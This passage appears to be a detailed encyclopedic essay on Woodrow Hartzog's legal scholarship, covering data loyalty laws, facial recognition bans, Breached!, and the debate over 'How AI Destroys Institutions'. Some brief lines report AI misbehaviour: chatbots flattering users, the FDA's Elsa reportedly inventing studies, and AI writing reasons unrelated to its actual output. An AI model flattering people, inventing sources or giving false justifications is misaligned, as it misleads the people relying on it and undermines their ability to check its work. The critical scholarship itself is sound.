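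Richards and Hartzog reply that the law often ranks competing loyalties. Khan and Pozen mention that a law firm's partners must sometimes put clients ahead of their fellow partners. Richards and Hartzog argue that users should likewise come before shareholders, and that a federal statute could override any conflicting state corporate law. Many laws, including the minimum wage, already cost shareholders money. Unlike Balkin, Richards and Hartzog are also willing to let the advertising model end. Targeted advertisements could continue only if they really served users, and if this ended markets that serve both advertisers and users, "so be it". They want competition law as well as a duty of loyalty, since "even loyal companies might need to be broken up".

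This deals well with the legal conflict, largely because Richards and Hartzog give up the business model that Balkin wanted to keep. But a company that earns money from disloyalty will still look for ways around the duty, so the duty's effectiveness depends on enforcement. Neither side has much evidence on whether passing a loyalty law would make legislatures less willing to support breaking up companies.

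Other critics find the duty too vague. Richards and Hartzog compare it to negligence, a standard that courts have made more precise case by case, and add that a little vagueness discourages companies from going right up to the legal limit. *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2022) sets out specific rules for collection, personalisation, gatekeeping, influencing and mediation.

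### Loyalty in bills and statutes

Several bills from 2019 used the term, but with very different meanings. Senator Brian Schatz's Data Care Act would have barred online services from using data to benefit themselves at a user's expense, but only if this caused material harm or would be unexpected and highly offensive. The loyalty section of another Senate bill mostly prohibited deceptive and harmful practices. A New York bill went furthest and would have required companies to act in consumers' best interests without regard to their own. None of the three became law.

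Utah has since enacted a narrow duty of loyalty in its law on state-endorsed digital identity, which took effect on May 6, 2026. The duty applies to those who process identity attributes such as a person's age or address (State of Utah, *Utah SB 275*, 2026). WashU Law's *Cordell Institute's Data Loyalty Framework Reflected in Utah's Landmark Digital ID Law* credits Richards and Hartzog's ideas, although both hold positions at the Cordell Institute, which has an interest in making that claim. Stanley's *Utah Passes Nation's Strongest Digital Identity Bill* (2026), written for the American Civil Liberties Union, calls the law the best state effort so far but notes some gaps.

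The legal blog Byte Back explains that the obligations bind only businesses that choose to join the programme. These businesses must also obtain explicit consent before they process any attribute, so loyalty in Utah supplements consent rather than replacing it.

Vermont considered a bill much closer to the original proposal. The Vermont General Assembly's *Vermont Duty of Data Loyalty Act* (2026), introduced that January, uses Richards and Hartzog's terms "trusting parties" and "exposure". It also defines a "decision space" that includes buttons, sliders and font choice, which closely matches Hartzog's view of design. The bill probably had little effect on the privacy law Vermont passed in 2026, since that year's new state laws largely follow the familiar framework, according to the law firm Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026).

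### The case for banning facial recognition

Hartzog usually wants to regulate a technology's design, but he and Selinger want facial recognition banned. "The future of human flourishing depends upon facial recognition technology being banned," they wrote in 2018, as quoted in Stanford CIS's *We Built an 'Unbelievable' (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*. In the same piece, Hartzog said he considers faces different from fingerprints because they are hard to hide, cameras can capture them from far away, and governments already hold databases of names and faces, such as driving licence records. The technology could therefore remove most of the obscurity people still have in public.

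In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (2019), Selinger and Hartzog argued that nobody can validly consent to facial surveillance because its risks are too opaque for people to understand what they are agreeing to. A shopper who agrees to a face scan at a store's door cannot know who will hold the faceprint in ten years or what else they will match it with. Selinger and Hartzog built on the work of Nancy Kim, a law professor who studies the limits of consent.

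Their other argument is that individual decisions, even perfectly informed ones, do not protect people's collective interest in moving about without being identified. To recognise the one customer who agreed, the shop's camera has to scan everyone who walks in. Each person who accepts the system also makes it more normal and harder for others to avoid.

Hartzog made a related point to *Nature*. Its article *Resisting the rise of facial recognition* reports that he is among the researchers who worry that laws requiring companies only to obtain consent are not strict enough. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, on which he wrote a chapter, lets people sue companies that collect faceprints without written permission. The law is unusually strong by American standards, but a company can still meet that requirement by getting a signed form.

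The argument from collective interests may apply too broadly, since phone location data and credit scores also affect people who never agreed to them, and few people would ban either outright. Selinger and Hartzog therefore need their claim that faces are special. They are less categorical about other uses, such as unlocking a phone, saying only that there is good reason to doubt that consent justifies them.

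### Regulated use and the Massachusetts commission

Supporters of regulated use say that a ban prevents the benefits as well as the abuses. *Law Enforcement's Pairing of Facial Recognition Technology with Body-Worn Cameras*, an essay critical of the practice, quotes the head of Axon, which makes body cameras. He considered it "too blunt" to reject the technology because someone might misuse it, and wanted people to weigh the benefits against the risks. The US Justice Department has stressed that officers could identify people in real time and that agencies would save the cost of paying staff to review video.

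Axon has a financial interest because it sells cameras, but the benefits are real, and a ban would also prevent uses most people would welcome, such as finding a missing child. The savings are a weaker argument from Hartzog's point of view, because he and his West Point co-authors had warned that laws become harsher when enforcement costs almost nothing.

Massachusetts chose to regulate police use of facial recognition in a police reform law of December 2020. Except in emergencies, officers had to obtain a court order before most facial recognition searches by showing that the search was relevant to a criminal investigation, which is easier than showing probable cause. The law also created a special commission to study the technology, and Hartzog served on it, according to his Boston University School of Law biography.

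In March 2022 the commission recommended stricter rules, but not a ban. Police would need a warrant based on probable cause to search for a suspect's face, the State Police would run searches centrally, defendants would be notified, and tracking people through public places would be prohibited. The legislature did not adopt these recommendations that session, so the weaker court-order rule remained in force.

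Hartzog again called a ban the only appropriate response to facial recognition in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* (2025), written with Selinger and Judy Hyojoo Rhee. They argue that even benign uses accustom people to the technology and so make mass surveillance more likely.

In *Privacy Nicks* (2024), Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan extended this argument to surveillance in general. They write that privacy law often relies on social norms to define violations, but people can get used to being watched. Because the law ignores small intrusions, such as a neighbour's doorbell camera or a visitor's smart glasses, these become normal, and the next intrusion then seems small too. The argument explains how people can lose a lot of privacy without any single event that a court would call a violation. Deciding which small intrusions the law should stop is harder,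 since banning them all would prohibit much of what people do with a phone camera.

### *Breached!*

Hartzog's second book, *Breached!* (2022), written with Solove, is about data security. When he joined Northeastern University, he admitted that he made security mistakes too, and that someone had broken into his email a few years earlier, probably because he had used the same simple password on several sites.

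Solove and Hartzog argue that the law focuses too much on the breached company and on the period just after the breach. States require the company to notify the people affected, regulators investigate it and customers sue it. By then the data has already been taken, and the company is often only one of several organisations at fault. In the 2013 attack on the retailer Target, for example, the intruders got in with credentials stolen from a heating and air-conditioning contractor. Software makers sell products with known weaknesses. Banks and other businesses that accept a Social Security number as proof of identity make stolen numbers valuable to thieves. Laws aimed mainly at the breached company give these other organisations little reason to change.

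The two authors want the law to make everyone who contributes to the risk responsible for it, much as public health policy tries to prevent the spread of disease as well as treat patients. They also want to bring privacy and security law closer together, because a company that collects less data has less data to lose. They want security designed for people who forget passwords and click on bad links, since training and blame have done little to change these habits.

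Wider responsibility would make cases harder to decide. A breach is a definite event, but a regulator would have to look for insecure products that nobody has attacked yet. If a contractor, a software maker and a retailer all contributed to a breach, a court would also have to divide the blame among them. The FTC's complaint against TRENDnet shows that existing law can apply to a manufacturer, but that case also came only after a break-in.

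## Boston University since 2022: proposals for AI law and the argument about institutions

Hartzog was a visiting professor at Boston University School of Law in 2020, and the school later hired him full-time. He probably started in autumn 2022, because the school's undated announcement, *BU Law Welcomes Woodrow Hartzog*, lists *Breached!* as a 2022 book and says he will teach information privacy law "this fall". By March 2026 he held the Randall chair. According to the school, he also teaches a seminar on civil liberties in digital society, which covers AI.

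Hartzog had written about automated decisions since his work with the West Point group, and AI took up a growing share of his writing at Boston University. In September 2023 he testified at a Senate hearing on AI legislation. He published the essay "Two AI Truths and a Lie" in 2024 and "Against AI Half Measures", with Richards, Ryan Durrie and Jordan Francis, in 2025. That December he and Jessica Silbey, a fellow law professor at Boston University, posted "How AI Destroys Institutions", which makes a much broader argument and calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". The *UC Law Journal* published the article in 2026, and readers have downloaded it more than 35,000 times from the research site SSRN.

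### Half measures and prohibitions

In the draft of *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey list what they consider half measures: ethics principles that companies write for themselves, individual remedies such as consent, and risk-management guardrails. They say transparency is necessary to hold companies to account, but is only a first step.

Hartzog and Silbey argue that even well-meant rules weaken in organisations where people are under pressure to make money or finish quickly. A guardrail that requires a clerk to check every AI recommendation works only while the clerk keeps checking, and they think it unreasonable to expect such willpower from everyone indefinitely.

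They would ban some practices that do more harm than good, such as facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data. They also call for changes to corporate governance and elections, and see promise in local action by schools and towns. In other recent work, Hartzog has continued to write about the duty of loyalty, which he and Richards applied to data about people's emotions in a 2025 book chapter.

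There is a good case for the lighter measures. Hartzog and Silbey themselves quote Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, who would allow AI in government offices on three conditions. A person must remain accountable for each decision, staff must be able to verify that the system works, and officials must not use AI where it would make the office less legitimate or less effective. Unlike a ban, such conditions can separate good uses from bad ones, since the same language model may help a tenant answer an eviction notice and help a landlord send out hundreds of them. Audits and disclosure also produce the evidence a legislature would need before banning anything. The phrase "risk-management guardrails" covers both checks a company runs on itself and checks by an outside body that can impose penalties, and Hartzog's objection is strongest against the first and weaker against the second.

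Consent fails in a more basic way when developers collect training data. Hartzog and Silbey cite the case of an artist who found photographs from private medical records in a popular AI training set. No website had asked the artist to agree to that use. Hartzog and Solove wrote about this kind of collection in "The Great Scrape" (2025), which examines the conflict between privacy law and scraping, the automated copying of data from websites. Scraping also undermines obscurity, because a program can copy millions of pages regardless of how hard each one is to find. A year earlier, the two had published "Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy as Control", whose title states Hartzog's old objection to user control more bluntly than *Privacy's Blueprint* did.

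### What counts as an institution

*How AI Destroys Institutions* began as a short, more hopeful sequel to "The Upside of Deep Fakes" (2019), in which Silbey and Hartzog had argued that faked videos mostly worsen old problems in journalism, education and elections, and that the damage might finally lead people to make deep repairs. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising the AI industry, gives Hartzog's account of what changed. The two found the threat "far more dire" than they had expected, and decided they had been too optimistic about the appetite for protecting institutions.

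Hartzog and Silbey define a civic institution as the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine, law or education. Medicine is an institution, while a hospital is an organisation that puts it into practice. Institutions have a purpose, give people roles within a hierarchy, build up expertise and need some independence from outside pressure. They last because people believe in their purpose and competence, and because they can change. For example, the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, turned to birth defects and premature birth after the polio vaccine succeeded.

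Hartzog and Silbey argue that the affordances of AI work against all of this. Their argument covers language models, predictive systems such as facial recognition, and automated decision systems such as content moderation. Misuse is a secondary concern for them. Hendrix (2026), introducing an interview with the pair in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, explains that they think AI mostly does this damage while working as intended.

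### The three charges

Hartzog and Silbey first argue that AI erodes expertise. When one employee takes over from another, the newcomer learns the work and adapts it to new conditions. If software takes over, nobody learns the work and the displaced employee gets no more practice. If the software makes mistakes, the remaining staff have to find and fix them. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that the institution is worse off whether or not the software makes mistakes.

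The evidence that using AI weakens skills is still thin. The argument relies on a survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. Less effort may weaken their skills over time, but a survey of this kind cannot establish that.

Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI short-circuits decisions by removing the points at which people would reflect or object. Suppose an insurer uses an AI filter to decide which medical bills to pay. The patient may learn only that the cost of care has gone up. The rule is inside the software, where the patient cannot challenge it and the insurer's own staff may never think about it. They cite the speeding-ticket experiment as an example of people handing moral choices over to machines.

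Software does not take personal risks to challenge an order either. Hartzog and Silbey recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a system error. The story is a good argument for letting people overrule machines, but it is weaker evidence that people in hierarchies reliably show such courage, since Petrov is famous for being an exception.

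Hartzog and Silbey's last charge is that AI isolates people. Chatbots flatter and adapt to their users, so people get less practice at dealing with others who disagree. Using chatbots also takes time away from neighbours and colleagues. For the workplace, they cite a survey on "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. Among recipients, 54 per cent came to see the colleague who sent it as less creative and 42 per cent as less trustworthy. This is evidence that bad output harms working relationships, but good output might not.

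### An unexplained tax bill

Hartzog and Silbey apply these charges to the rule of law, higher education, the press and democratic life. Their clearest examples concern the rule of law, which requires officials to use their power predictably and give public reasons for what they do.

In one hypothetical example, the government tells a woman that she owes $100,000 in back taxes and that it will put liens on her home and earnings until she pays. When she contests the bill, officials reply that a new AI system has been finding many such debts. They do not know exactly how it arrived at hers, but they assume that it is thorough, unbiased and free of calculation errors. In a second example, a judge gives a defendant a much longer sentence than the prosecutor recommended or similar defendants received. The judge says that an AI system calculated the best balance between deterrence, rehabilitation,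 retribution and incapacitation, and that nobody can know how it did so but the method is reliable.

Hartzog and Silbey consider both decisions arbitrary. If nobody can explain a decision, the person it harms cannot hold anyone to account for it, and nobody can tell whether the next person in the same position would be treated the same way. They add that some questions in criminal law, such as whether a defendant has taken responsibility, require a person to weigh a story and cannot be reduced to statistics.

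Neither example depends on the system being wrong. The woman may owe the money and still have no way to dispute it. This makes the examples more durable than much of the article, but they apply only to unexplained decisions. A better tax system could list each item of income and the rule it applied, and an official could check and sign the list, which would remove most of the objection in the first example.

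The sentencing example is harder to fix. An AI system can write fluent reasons that had nothing to do with the number it produced. Judges may do the same, but they are public officials who have to answer for the sentence.

### If the systems work well

Other parts of the article do assume that AI does its work badly. Hartzog and Silbey write that hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, are mathematically inevitable. They mention Elsa, an AI system at the Food and Drug Administration that reportedly invented studies. They also write that AI produces mediocre content and rarely generates original ideas, and that predictive systems work only if nothing else changes.

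Several of these premises now look weaker. Some errors are inevitable, but we can't infer from this how many there will be or whether people would make fewer. Sag recounts in *AI, Accommodations, and Assessment Integrity* that in January 2023 ChatGPT averaged a C+ on four law exams at Minnesota. OpenAI's later model o3 took eight exams at Maryland and earned three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B. A 2026 follow-up found that performance had levelled off in the A range.

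Exams are not legal practice, but language models have also been compared with law professors as teachers. Spill's *Eventually the steam drill always wins* quotes a study in which law professors, on average, preferred language models' answers to those of other instructors. About 3.5 per cent of the answers from two Google systems were rated harmful. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1 per cent, which was better than the Google systems, to almost 40 per cent.

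In June 2026 Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, shared a law review article about the future of legal scholarship that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had generated in less than an hour, as TaxProf Blog's *Perlman* (2026) reports. The example shows the model's speed more than the quality of its work. There is stronger evidence against the claim about original ideas, since AI systems have now solved major open problems in mathematics.

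The premises about skills, reasons and human contact do not depend on AI making errors, and better systems may make the problems worse. A student has more reason to let a model write an essay if it will get an A than if it will get a C+. A judge who has seen the system be right a hundred times has less reason to check it the next time. Hartzog and Silbey could drop most of what they write about errors and still argue that people lose something by relying on good tools, but they would then have to show that the loss outweighs the benefits.

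### Compared to what?

Perlman pressed this point in a January 2026 response. He objects that Hartzog and Silbey say AI destroys institutions without saying what they are comparing it with. In the abstract, reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he writes that they seem to have in mind institutions as they ought to function, and that real ones often fall short.

Paul Horwitz, a constitutional scholar who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, quotes Perlman's best example, which is that someone who cannot afford a lawyer must choose between imperfect AI help and no help. In *AI and Legal Education*, a letter to colleagues, Chesney (2026), the law dean at the University of Texas at Austin, also counts wider access to justice among the reasons to be excited about AI. Horwitz notes that law deans have donors and competitors to think about, and that Perlman disclosed using Claude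 to help draft his response, but neither fact settles the question about access to justice.

Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time", and add in a footnote that removing AI would not necessarily fix them. But they also claim that AI will do substantial harm "even in its most optimal deployments", and Perlman's question is a strong objection to that claim. If AI lets a housing court understand what thousands of tenants without lawyers are trying to tell it, the court may gain more legitimacy than it loses. The question is a much weaker objection to the example of the tax bill. Real tax offices make mistakes and keep people waiting, but a tax demand is worse when nobody can explain it.

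Horwitz describes Perlman's approach as ordinary cost-benefit analysis and suggests that Hartzog and Silbey are arguing for precaution, on the grounds that the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible. This is a fair reading, and it explains why they say so little about benefits. It also means they need to show that the harm would be irreversible. They mostly infer this from economic incentives and the effects of earlier technologies.

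### A decline that began earlier

Horwitz admires the article for treating institutions as social processes instead of machines for producing outputs, but he questions its timing. He calls AI an "accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". His example is from 2020, when reporters at the *New York Times* criticised James Bennet, who edited the separate opinion pages. The publisher gave in to demands that Bennet attend all-staff meetings, and later fired him. Horwitz takes this as a sign that people had stopped accepting the paper's roles and hierarchy well before AI could have flattened them.

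Hartzog and Silbey's own sources support him. Their chapter on democracy relies on Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone*, which traces Americans' withdrawal from community life to the last third of the twentieth century. They also write that the internet and smartphones had already isolated people. Their "textbook example" of AI damaging government is DOGE, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, which used AI to monitor federal workers and to combine data that agencies had deliberately kept apart. But DOGE's leaders wanted to automate as much of government as they could, so it is hard to separate the software's effects from its users' intentions. The evidence better supports the claim that AI speeds up the decline than the claim in the title.

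Marcus praised the paper but wanted a different change to the title. He hoped Hartzog and Silbey would insert "Generative" before "AI", because he thought their critique applied to current approaches, not to every conceivable kind of AI. They kept the title, although the abstract refers to "current AI systems". Marcus's version would suit the passages on flattery and mediocre text, but it would exclude some of their strongest cases, including a Dutch system under which about 30,000 parents were falsely accused of welfare fraud and left without recourse. That system made predictions about people and did not involve chatbots.

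### Diagnosis and remedy

In March 2026 Alan Rozenshtein, research director at the legal site Lawfare, interviewed Silbey and Hartzog. In the interview, *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026), they discussed the tension between the article's sweeping diagnosis and its more incremental remedies. The gap is wide, because banning bulk sales of personal data and police use of facial recognition, both of which were happening before chatbots became popular, would leave language models in courts, classrooms and newsrooms, where the article locates much of the danger.

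The three also discussed the case for building AI tools for particular institutions instead of putting general-purpose systems everywhere. A law school, for example, might want a tool that finds cases for students but does not write their memos. This proposal does not fit well with the phrase "death sentence", because it implies that a different design could do less harm. The proposal is much closer to what Hartzog has argued about other technologies since 2011.

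A footnote in the article gives a precedent for this. Commercial legal databases, including Lexis, once offered universities cheap access if law schools trained students on their platforms. Some universities responded by keeping the technology but taking control of it, building free public collections of legal materials such as Cornell's Legal Information Institute.
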